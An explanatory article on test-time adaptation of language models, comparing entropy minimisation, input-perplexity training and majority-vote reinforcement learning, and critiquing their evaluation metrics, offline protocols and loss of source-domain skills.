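# Test-time adaptation of language models and the loss of source-domain knowledge

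## Adapting a language model while it is in use

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, often billions of them. Normally a developer freezes the parameters after training and releases the model, so every user gets the same ones. Test-time adaptation continues to update the parameters after release, using only the inputs the model receives in use, without correct answers.

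People use language models on text unlike the training set, and performance tends to drop when they do. Adaptation during use is meant to counter this, but it is still mostly experimental. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* that the models the public uses are typically frozen, and that outsiders reach them through an interface that gives no access to the parameters. Researchers therefore tend to work with models whose parameters anyone can download, such as the Llama and Qwen families, and simulate the stream of users.

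### Source, target and the ways they differ

The source domain is the data and tasks that developers trained the model on before release. The target domain is the data and tasks that the model adapts to while in use. A distribution shift is a statistical difference between the two domains.

In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 medical questions as a target domain for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The questions come from dialogues that ChatGPT wrote to imitate patients talking to doctors. In one, the patient reports hostility towards his family, trouble moving and slurred speech, and the reference answer suggests delirium and orders tests. Llama's training text certainly contained medicine already, so the target differs from it mainly in how much of the text is medical and how it is written. Domain labels can be even less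 exact. The sample question they print for their finance set asks for a Halloween outfit, because the underlying dataset mixes general instructions with financial ones.

There are several kinds of distribution shift, and unlabelled inputs provide more information about some than others. For example, a clinic might train a model to sort messages into urgent and routine. Here, x is a message, y is its correct label, and p is the probability of each.

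In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x), the relation between message and label, stays the same. Suppose a clinic's model was trained on notes typed by nurses, but patients now write their own messages, with slang and misspellings. A message describing a stroke is still as urgent as before. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Flu season might raise the share of urgent messages from one in twenty to one in four, though urgent messages read the same as in summer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines both and adds that real shifts often combine them. In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. For example, a new guideline makes mild fever urgent for patients on a certain drug, so the same words now need a different label.

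A new task is a larger change, as when the clinic asks its sorting model to summarise each message for the doctor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength*, test this case separately. They train on eight language tasks, then adapt either to ten new tasks or to altered, held-out inputs from the original eight.

Slang appears in the messages, and a flu season affects them indirectly. A new guideline may change the right answers without changing the messages, in which case the model can't learn about the change by reading them. The medical stream probably has some of this problem too, since the expected answers are written in the voice of ChatGPT playing a doctor, which the model can't learn from the questions alone.

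### The update

Most of the methods take repeated steps of one form:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(x; θ)

Here θ (theta) denotes the parameters before the step, θ′ the parameters after it, and x the input. The loss L is a single number that the procedure is designed to reduce. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast L changes as that parameter increases. The update subtracts the gradient so that each parameter moves in the direction that lowers L. The learning rate η (eta) controls the size of the step. For example, if a parameter is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48.

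In ordinary supervised training, the loss compares the model's output with the correct answer y. The formula here doesn't include y, so L has to be an unsupervised objective, such as how uncertain the model is or how badly it predicts the text of the question. A small enough step against the gradient lowers L, but the formula doesn't ensure that a lower L means more accurate answers. It also doesn't refer to the source domain unless someone adds a term for it.

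### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques fit a model to new material, and they differ in what information they need and in whether they alter the parameters.

| Method | What it draws on | Does it change parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Target inputs with correct answers | Yes, usually before release |
| Retrieval | Documents fetched from an outside store into the prompt | No |
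| Prompting with examples | Worked examples placed in the prompt | No |
| Test-time training with stored source data | The current input plus related source examples | Yes, in use |
| Test-time adaptation | Target inputs alone | Yes, in use |

For the medical stream, test-time adaptation uses only the patients' questions and the model. Fine-tuning would require doctors to write reference answers, retrieval would fetch textbook pages, and prompting would place a few solved consultations before the new question. Test-time training with stored data would look up similar passages in the training set and take gradient steps on them. Hu and colleagues object that this assumes the training set is still available and adds a search to every question.

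Researchers use the term "test-time adaptation" in different ways. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) applies it to putting many examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues also leave the weights unchanged, but have the model write rules for itself that are included in later prompts. Niu and colleagues trace an older meaning of "test-time training", in which developers add an auxiliary task to the original training and the deployed model then trains on that task with each unlabelled input, without needing the source data. Methods also differ in what they keep from the source domain. Some keep labelled examples, some keep only summary statistics, and some keep only the model. Zhang and colleagues, who adapt without target labels, keep a small fixed buffer of labelled source examples.

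The narrower sense of adaptation, a change to the model's parameters, is the useful one for studying lost knowledge, because such a change lasts until someone restores the original values. Deleting a rule from a prompt leaves the model exactly as it was before the rule was added.

### Which parameters may change

Test-time adaptation can update every parameter. This gives the most freedom to fit the target domain, but it uses the most memory and lets a misleading signal alter the whole model.

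At the other extreme, adaptation can change only the normalisation parameters. Normalisation layers rescale the signals passing between a network's main computations, using a learned scale, and in some designs a learned shift, for each channel. A layer 4,096 channels wide therefore has 4,096 or 8,192 such parameters. The original version of Tent, a 2021 image-recognition method repeatedly used as a baseline in work on language models, changes only these parameters.

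The usual choice for language models is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and the method adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, where the rank r is small. For example, a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

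Hu and colleagues use rank 8 on the medical stream and adapt only the query and value matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. These restrictions limit the directions in which the weights can change but not the size of the change, since a large learning rate can make the update BA arbitrarily large.

### Resetting and carrying forward

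An adapter can be discarded after each question or kept for the next one. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) attach a fresh adapter for each prompt, take up to five gradient steps on the prompt's own text, generate the answer and then discard the adapter. They do this because real prompts are varied, and what the adapter learns from one may not help with the next, or may even make the answer worse. In a stream of medical questions, adapting to the patient with slurred speech would therefore have no effect on the answer about the next patient.

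The model has to adapt within a handful of steps. Xu and colleagues observe that three steps at a conventional fine-tuning rate of about 0.00001 leave it practically unchanged. They start from 0.01 instead, a thousand times higher, and train a small auxiliary network to scale that rate for each layer and step.

The online version of the medical experiment keeps one adapter throughout instead of resetting it, so whatever the model learns from early questions, including any mistake, carries over to later ones. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies this arrangement over long sequences of changing domains, where models are prone to collapse into degenerate outputs, and treats when and how much to reset as decisions to make during adaptation. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025), a model acting in an environment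 such as a website keeps its updates only within an episode, adjusting one small vector at every turn and resetting it to zero when a new episode begins.

### Answering before or after training on the test set

In the offline protocol, as Hu and colleagues run it, the model trains on all 5,000 questions, without their reference answers, before answering any of them. In the online protocol, questions arrive in sequence, and the model must answer each one without access to those that follow. Online methods differ in whether the model updates on a question before or after answering it. In the long-sequence protocol of *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, the model predicts and is scored before it updates, so no input benefits from its own update. Xu and colleagues instead adapt the model to each prompt before it answers.

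The medical result depends heavily on whether the model is adapted offline or online. Hu and colleagues score answers with Rouge-Lsum, which measures overlap in wording with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The unadapted Llama model scores 0.1265. Their method, which trains the model to predict the question text better, scores 0.2372 offline and 0.1340 online, where the questions arrive in order. The online gain is about 7% of the offline gain.

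The gap between the offline and online results should not be attributed entirely to seeing the questions in advance, because the two versions also update at different rates. Hu and colleagues list a batch size of one for their main, offline runs, so the model can change after almost every question. Their online version updates once per hundred questions, or at most fifty times over the stream, and the first hundred patients get the unadapted model. On the agriculture questions, however, the online version scores higher than the offline one (0.1579 against 0.1319). ChatGPT wrote the medical reference answers, so a correct diagnosis in different words scores badly, and some of the improvement may well come from sounding more like ChatGPT.

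Offline results are poor evidence of how a model will perform in a live service. They are relevant to users with a backlog, such as a hospital with 5,000 unanswered letters, who can train the model on all of it before replying to anything. Zheng and colleagues make the same criticism of test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for agreeing with its own consensus answer. They point out that the method typically trains on the test set before the final evaluation, while real requests arrive one after another.

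### Two separate harms

Adaptation can make a model worse on the target domain. Hu and colleagues tested a language-model version of Tent, which trains a model to be more certain of its predictions, on the same medical questions. The score fell from 0.1265 to 0.0105 offline and 0.0142 online, and the answers had almost no wording in common with the references.

Resetting after each prompt does not protect against this. Xu and colleagues tested a plain version of their protocol, with one fixed learning rate, on a mixed benchmark of specialist, instruction and reasoning questions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.2327 unadapted, 0.2325 after one step on each prompt and 0.0029 after five. The adapter was reset for each prompt and had rank 4, so neither accumulated error nor a large number of trainable parameters can explain the fall. Under the same fixed-rate protocol, a Qwen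 model with 32 billion parameters rose slightly, from 0.0987 to 0.1004. Models evidently differ considerably in how much adaptation they tolerate.

The other harm is that the model loses some of what it could do before. To look for this loss, Hu and colleagues adapted a Llama model to their specialist domains and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Updating all the parameters reduced the model's arithmetic performance more than updating a low-rank adapter did. Arithmetic is only one part of the source domain, so a model might keep it while losing something nobody tested.

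Adaptation can make a model worse at the task it is adapting to or worse at tasks it could already do, and either can happen without the other. A model adapted to medical questions could answer them better but do arithmetic worse, and testing it only on medical questions would show only the improvement. If the model is reset after every prompt, adaptation can still ruin the answer to one patient's question, but later users are unaffected because the reset restores the original model.

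How much the loss of old abilities matters depends on who still needs them. Zhang and colleagues say that they aim at target performance, that they retain source structure where it serves that aim, and that the source model remains available separately. Their target accuracies therefore don't show that the adapted model can still do its old tasks. This approach is reasonable for a clinic that can send medical questions to the adapted copy and everything else to the original. A clinic that runs a single model for diagnosis and billing has no original to fall back on, so it would have to test the adapted model on billing too.

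## Training on certainty and training on the input text

Some researchers adapt a model by training it to be more certain of its own output, and others by training it to predict the text of the questions it receives. Both groups need a further argument that a lower loss leads to better answers.

### What an entropy step does

Before writing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely it spreads that probability:

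H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of option c, and the sum runs over all options. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). It would be 1.10 nats, the maximum for three options, if the probabilities were equal, and zero if one token had probability 1.

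The model gets these probabilities by computing a raw score for each token, called a logit, then exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total. The slope of the entropy with respect to logit z_j is

∂H/∂z_j = −p_j (log p_j + H)

For the three tokens, the slopes are −0.168, +0.052 and +0.116. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the first logit rises and the other two fall. A step of size 1 taken directly on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17 and lowers the entropy to 0.98. The calculation doesn't depend on which token is correct, so if it was the second, the probability of the correct token has dropped from 0.30 to 0.27.

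Sharpening a prediction makes the model's top choice more probable but does not change which token that is. A model that always picks its most probable token would therefore give the same answer as before. Entropy minimisation can improve such a model's accuracy only indirectly, because training on easy inputs changes parameters that all inputs share, which may change the model's choice on harder ones. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, sharpening directly affects its output by making it pick the top choice more often.

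Entropy cannot go below zero, and a model can reach zero on every input by always giving the same answer with probability 1. For example, a clinic's sorting model would have the lowest possible loss if it marked every message as routine with complete certainty, including messages that describe strokes. Further entropy training would not correct this model, because the slope above is zero for every logit when one probability is 1 and the rest are 0.

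### Tent and image classifiers

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) made entropy a standard loss for adapting image classifiers. On corrupted photographs, a classifier's more confident predictions were more often right, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and error. These correlations across images for a fixed model make the loss plausible, but they don't show that training a model to be more confident makes it more accurate.

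Tent processes images in batches. For each batch, it re-estimates the average and spread that the normalisation layers use, then takes a gradient step on those layers' scales and shifts to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. On ImageNet-C, a large set of artificially corrupted photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone.

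On a smaller set, CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted classifier got 40.8% of the most heavily corrupted images wrong. Re-estimating the statistics reduced this to 17.3%, and the entropy steps reduced it further to 14.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from re-estimating the statistics. Llama and Qwen models can't benefit from this step because they normalise each token's signals separately and store no such statistics.

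Wang and colleagues knew that minimising entropy on a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class the model already favours. They therefore optimise over a whole batch, using parameters shared by every image in it. This makes collapse harder, especially when so few parameters are updated, but still possible, because giving every image the same answer with full confidence also produces zero entropy.

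The digit experiments suggest that Tent works when the classifier is already mostly right. Adapting a classifier from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. In the other direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of that classifier's predictions were wrong to begin with, so Tent mostly made it more certain of its mistakes.

### The entropy of a whole answer

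An image classifier makes one prediction per image, while a language model makes one per token, and each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. Hu and colleagues tested a language-model version of Tent in which the model generates 80 tokens and the update lowers the entropy of those 80 predictions. Zheng and colleagues reuse this design in their comparisons, so poor results for Tent in both papers would partly reflect the same design choices.

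What lowering the entropy of a whole answer ought to involve is less obvious than it looks. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive the exact gradient:

∇H = E[Ĥ(y) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)]

Here y is an answer sampled from the model, Ĥ(y) is the sum of the token entropies along it, and E is the average over possible answers. Training on the ∇Ĥ(y) term sharpens each token's distribution while the text stays fixed. The ∇log p(y) term moves probability towards answers on which the model stays certain throughout.

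Suppose an answer can start with "Yes" or "It", each with probability 0.5. The rest of the answer is certain after "Yes" but highly uncertain after "It". Minimising entropy token by token doesn't change the probabilities of the first word, because the entropy gradient is zero when they are equal. The ∇log p(y) term does favour "Yes", because answers that start that way have less total entropy. This is mathematically correct, but it may make the model's answers worse if the careful answer starts with "It depends".

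Many earlier methods generate one answer and minimise the token entropies along it, which leaves out the ∇log p(y) term. Huang and colleagues include both terms and report consistent gains for Whisper, a speech recogniser, across more than 20 domains of noise, accents and languages. Their correction makes the descent more accurate but does not move the minimum. Ĥ(y) is a sum over tokens, so an answer that ends immediately with full certainty still has zero entropy.

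Speech is a favourable case because nearly every word in a recording has only one correct transcription. *SLM-TTA* (2025) found that entropy-minimization steps cut a spoken language model's error on clear recordings of read English from 5.83% to 5.23%. With more steps and no filter on the predictions used for training, the error rose again to 5.49%. A patient's question, however, has many acceptable answers, each of which can be worded in many ways. The model spreads its probability over them, and the resulting entropy does not indicate an error.

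Hu and colleagues also tested EATA, a variant of Tent that trains only on selected inputs. On a set of general instructions, a Qwen model adapted with EATA scored exactly zero on every measure of word overlap and on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations. The other collapsed models all scored at least 0.4 on BERTScore, so this one was probably giving empty answers.

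### Predicting the question

Hu and colleagues propose to train on the input instead. Their method, TLM, lowers the perplexity of the question, which for a text of T tokens is

P(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)))

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in turn to the three tokens of a short text, its perplexity on that text is about 4.6, the same as for an even choice among about 4.6 options at each token.

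A model that predicts the same token everywhere does badly on the input-text loss, because the targets are words that somebody wrote and the model is wrong wherever the text has a different token. But a model can become very good at predicting patients' questions without getting better at answering them. Hu and colleagues use a first-order argument to connect the two skills.

Let g_x be the gradient of log P(x), the log-probability of the question, and g_y the gradient of log P(y | x), the log-probability of the reference answer given the question. A step that makes the question more likely is θ′ = θ + η g_x. For a small learning rate η, a Taylor expansion gives

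log P(y | x; θ′) ≈ log P(y | x; θ) + η (g_x · g_y)

with an error that shrinks as η². The dot product g_x · g_y multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. In a model with two parameters, g_x = (2, 1) and g_y = (1, −1) give 2 − 1 = 1, so the step makes the answer more likely. If g_y were (−1, 1), the product would be −1, and the same step would make the answer less likely.

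The outcome therefore depends on the sign of g_x · g_y. Hu and colleagues assume that this product is never negative when the question and answer are closely related in meaning. To check, they ran 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The product was non-negative in 395 batches (98.75%) and averaged +5.60.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because a batch average can hide many failures. Suppose the product were +1 for 65% of pairs and −1 for the other 35%, independently. About 99% of batches of 50 would still average zero or more, even though the step would harm about a third of the answers. The figure shows that the gradients align on average, which is useful for a method that carries one adapter through thousands of questions, but it gives much less assurance about any one patient.

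The pairs also came from the four specialist datasets on which TLM reports its largest gains, so we can't infer from them whether alignment holds for other kinds of question. And the argument covers one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas the runs take thousands of steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter and so doesn't follow the gradient exactly.

A more basic difficulty is that a wrong answer can become more likely too. The model's choice between the right answer y and a wrong answer w depends on the gap between their log-probabilities, which changes by about η g_x · (g_y − g_w). This change can be negative even when g_x · g_y is positive.

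One of the agriculture questions asks why cassava grown from stem cuttings matures faster than cassava grown from seed. The reference answer is that the cuttings have a head start and root quickly. Training on the question makes the phrase "stem cuttings" more likely, and this alone raises the probability of the reference answer. It raises the probability of any wrong explanation that mentions stem cuttings in the same way.

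Hu and colleagues offer some further evidence. As they trained a Llama model for longer on each specialist subject, the perplexities of questions and of reference answers fell together. They plot normalised values, so the curves show the direction of the change but not its size.

Training on the input text can also cause collapse. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after five steps of training on the text of its prompts.

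### TLM's results

To test TLM, Hu and colleagues assembled ten datasets and sampled 5,000 questions from each. Four cover specialist subjects, three contain general instructions and three test reasoning. They adapted three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion, all released in 2023 or 2024. The main runs were offline.

The table gives the Rouge-Lsum scores for two of the models on the specialist subjects.

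| Model and subject | Unadapted | Tent | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, geography | 0.2450 | 0.0778 | 0.3212 |
| Llama 3 8B, agriculture | 0.0834 | 0.0067 | 0.1319 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | 0.1265 | 0.0105 | 0.2372 |
| Llama 3 8B, finance | 0.2329 | 0.0372 | 0.3242 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, geography | 0.2649 | 0.2362 | 0.3081 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, agriculture | 0.0981 | 0.1180 | 0.1652 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medicine | 0.1313 | 0.0524 | 0.2394 |
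| Qwen 2.5 7B, finance | 0.2739 | 0.1648 | 0.3311 |

TLM beat the unadapted model in all 28 combinations of the four models with the specialist and instruction datasets. TLM skips questions that the model already predicts well, but skipping them adds little. The Llama 8B model still scored 0.3190 on geography without this step.

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% on specialist knowledge, which slightly overstates their results. The Qwen model gained about 16% on geography, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama model gained about 16% on finance.

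Online adaptation produced smaller gains than offline adaptation on geography and finance, as it did on medicine but not on agriculture. The Llama 8B model scored 0.2787 on geography, where its gain was a little under half the offline gain, and 0.2455 on finance, where its gain was about a seventh of the offline gain. Tent still scored far below the unadapted model on both.

The entropy methods lowered the score in most combinations, often to almost nothing. There were exceptions: Tent improved the Qwen model on agriculture, and EATA took the 13-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.2800 on geography, above TLM's 0.2668. Tent's failure on these long free-text answers is the best-supported finding in the comparison, because a fall from 0.2450 to 0.0778 is hard to attribute to a change of style.

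### Knowledge or wording

It's harder to say what TLM's improvements consist of, because ROUGE scores in their usual form penalise extra words as well as rewarding overlap. The reference answer about cassava is 21 words long. If a model writes 200 words and matches 14 of the 21 in order, its score is 2 × 14 / (21 + 200) = 0.13. If it cuts the answer to 40 words and keeps the same 14, the score becomes 2 × 14 / (21 + 40) = 0.46. Shortening the answer more than triples the score without adding any knowledge of cassava.

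Chat models tend to write at length, and the unadapted scores on agriculture are very low (about 0.08 to 0.10). Learning to answer briefly, in a style closer to the dataset's, could therefore produce gains as large as TLM's. The questions contain some knowledge. For example, the cassava question presupposes that cuttings mature faster than seed, which a model might not have known. But it doesn't include the reason, which the model has to supply in its answer.

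Hu and colleagues also report BERTScore and BLEURT, two measures meant to capture meaning better than word overlap does. BLEURT uses a model trained on human ratings of text. With TLM, both measures rose along with Rouge-Lsum in 24 of the 28 combinations, so the gains probably don't come only from matching the reference's exact words. In the other four, one of the two measures fell. For example, the smallest Llama model's Rouge-Lsum score on geography rose from 0.2395 to 0.2893, while its BLEURT score fell from −0.68 to −0.73.

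The metrics conflict much more on Tent's one improvement with the Qwen model, which was on agriculture. Rouge-Lsum rose from 0.0981 to 0.1180, but BLEURT fell from −0.72 to −1.16. The Rouge-Lsum gain looks like an accident of wording. BLEURT and BERTScore also compare the answer with a single reference, and neither checks facts. A fair test of knowledge would have experts mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, or use questions with short answers that are either right or wrong.

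The three reasoning datasets come closest to the latter, since their final answers are scored as matching or not. TLM raised scores on these too, for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though seven of the gains were under 1.5 percentage points.

The largest gain was on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, where the smallest Llama model went from 77.6% to 91.0%. Hu and colleagues drew 5,000 problems from GSM8K's public training and test sets, and most must have come from the much larger training set. Llama may have been trained on many of them, with their solutions, before release. Training on the questions at test time could have helped the model recall memorised solutions or improved how it formats its answers, and exact-match scoring can't distinguish either effect from better arithmetic.

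Some evidence for input-based training doesn't depend on matching a reference answer's style. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, update a small set of fast-changing weights as the model reads a long prompt. They train the update to match the model's own internal representation at the next position, rather than the next token as TLM does. On RULER, a set of tests that require finding and using information in long prompts, this raised the scores of four models by 2.9 to 4.1 points. However, RULER prompts contain the facts the model needs, so the result supports adaptation as a way of remembering a long prompt but provides little evidence that it would help with a short medical question whose answer isn't in the text.

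### Combining the two losses

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *You only need 4 extra tokens*, argue that input and output losses each cover a weakness of the other. Lowering the question's perplexity adapts the model to the vocabulary of a new domain but doesn't control the text it generates. Lowering the entropy of its output affects that text but can cause repetition and collapse. Their method, SyTTA, uses both losses.

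For each question, the model generates the first few tokens of an answer, usually between 4 and 16. SyTTA then lowers the perplexity of the question and the entropy of the predictions along that short opening. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Writing p for the original model's distribution over the next token and p′ for the adapted one, the output part of the loss at each position is

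H(p′) + λ Σ p′ log(p′/p)

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the adapted model puts probability on tokens that were unlikely under the original model. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

During training, SyTTA gives more weight to whichever loss is currently larger. It limits how unequal the weights can be, because the output loss can be orders of magnitude larger than the input loss, which would otherwise have little effect.

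How much the KL penalty helps depends on λ. For a single token, if λ is 1 or less, the best p′ still puts all the probability on the original model's most likely token. If λ is greater than 1, the best p′ is proportional to p raised to the power λ/(λ − 1). With λ = 2, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

The penalty therefore raises the loss when the adapted model gives every patient the same answer, provided that the original model answered them differently. It also keeps the original model's top-ranked answer in first place even when that answer is wrong. Any correction has to come from the perplexity loss or from the effect of training on other questions.

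Xu, Yao and colleagues report that four extra tokens per question raised the Qwen 7B model's Rouge-Lsum score on agriculture by over 120%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, TLM improved the same model by 68% on that subject, though the two papers' set-ups may differ.

SyTTA adapts on the same questions it then answers, as offline TLM does, and resets the model when the domain changes. The doubts about ROUGE apply at least as strongly here, because the first four tokens of an answer often set its style, such as whether it opens with a pleasantry or goes straight to the reason, before any facts appear. A large gain from training on such a short opening therefore fits a change of style fairly well. It could also fit the paper's explanation that the model already has the knowledge but misreads what the question is asking for. The paper's example is a Scottish speaker who asks for "messages and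 a piece", meaning groceries and a sandwich.

### Where entropy minimisation helps

Tent clearly didn't destroy the model on mathematics, as it had on many specialist questions. On GSM8K, the Qwen 7B model scored 0.8378 unadapted, 0.8424 with TLM and 0.8455 with Tent. COME, a more conservative entropy method, did best with 0.8556. Tent's lead over TLM is about 15 questions out of 5,000, and each score has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so it is uncertain which of the two is better.

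The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues list a rate of 0.000001 for the reasoning datasets, one-fiftieth of the rate for the specialist datasets. If their Tent runs used the same rates, Tent may have done little harm on GSM8K mainly because it changed the model so little. The Llama 8B model's GSM8K score also stayed close to its starting value under Tent (0.7578 against 0.7610).

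Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, report much larger effects. They took a Qwen model already specialised in mathematics and trained it for ten steps to lower the entropy of its own solutions to one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 53.0 to 78.8, and its average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.3 to 56.0. That average is comparable with those of models trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of problems with known answers.

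A single training problem about a sail can't teach a model that much mathematics. Gao and colleagues describe entropy minimisation as reshaping the model's output distribution, not as learning. They assume that a model's correct solutions generally have lower entropy than its incorrect ones. Where that is true, concentrating probability on the low-entropy solutions makes the model more likely to give correct solutions that it could already produce.

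Two other papers offer similar evidence. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) describes earlier work in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched GPT-4o on scientific programming problems when entropy was lowered during generation, without updating any parameters. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains from entropy minimisation across several model families and five benchmarks. Some of its largest gains came from Qwen mathematics models that had started at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. Learning to present answers in the expected form can account for much of these gains.

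The experiment with the sail problem also used more information than a deployed system would have. Gao and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised, but they checked the model's attempts against the known solution to find a problem it got right only some of the time. (They give the solution as 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is about 12.7.) Average scores could differ by a factor of two between runs that changed only the random seed, and the comparison across models uses peak scores.

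The stopping point also matters. In the mathematics results, accuracy peaked at around step 10 and then declined, while the entropy loss kept falling. A clinic watching only the loss would think the model was still improving and keep training. This decline is the mathematics result most relevant to adaptation in use, where the stream of questions may never end. In the specialist experiments, Tent took gradients on all 5,000 questions.

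The starting model matters at least as much. With the same method, a general Qwen 7B model improved from 29.6% to 37.3%, while a Llama 8B model rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%. A model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a model's outputs are already narrow, so further sharpening locks in overconfident ones.

The papers therefore conflict less than they first appear to. A mathematics problem has one right answer, which a capable model can often reach by several routes, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found that confidence tracks accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, where the answer usually is. In a paragraph of medical advice, most of the entropy comes from the choice of wording, and reducing it for thousands of steps pushes the model towards short or repetitive text. Entropy minimisation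 seems to work when it is applied briefly to a model that is already right fairly often. No one has shown that it can safely run unattended on a stream of open-ended questions, and Tent's scores on the specialist datasets are a good reason to expect that it can't.

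## Using the model's majority answer as a label

Entropy minimisation improved mathematics scores when the model's preferred answers were already right fairly often. Another family of methods relies on this tendency more directly, by having the model answer a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. Researchers call a model's answer a pseudo-label when training treats it as correct.

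### Sampling, voting and rewarding

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. The reward usually comes from comparing the answer with a known solution. TTRL replaces the known solution with a vote:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to the question, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the solutions differ.
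2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one, y*.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is y* and 0 otherwise.
4. The parameters take a step that raises the expected reward, based on 32 of the 64 solutions.

The step has the form

θ′ = θ + η∇E[r(y, y*)]

where r is the reward for a solution y and E is the average over the solutions the model might write. The sign is positive because the aim is to increase the reward.

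Suppose a model's five solutions to a problem end in 12, 15, 12, 12 and 15. The majority answer is 12, so the three solutions that reached it get the reward. If the right answer is 15, this step makes the model worse at the problem.

The vote compares only final answers, so two solutions that reach 12 by different routes count as votes for the same answer. But this only works if a program can tell that two answers are the same. Two paragraphs of advice to a patient almost never match, so TTRL in this form can't run on the medical questions that Hu and colleagues used.

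### The original results

Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark separately and then tested on the same questions, so the protocol is offline. They ran 80 training episodes on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. AMC is an easier competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows the percentage of sampled answers that were right before and after TTRL.

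| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is the first one, a gain of 27.3 points, or about eight problems out of 30. In slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues instead give scores of 16.7 and 43.3. These correspond to 5 and 13 problems out of 30, so they probably come from a single answer per problem, whereas the paper averages over 16 answers.

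After TTRL, the average score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on AMC was more than 20 points above the initial score of its majority answers. Training the model only to repeat those original answers could not have produced this gain. As the model improves on some questions, its votes on others can improve too, and those votes supply the next round of labels. On MATH-500, TTRL came close to the accuracy that Zuo and colleagues got by training on the true answers to the test questions.

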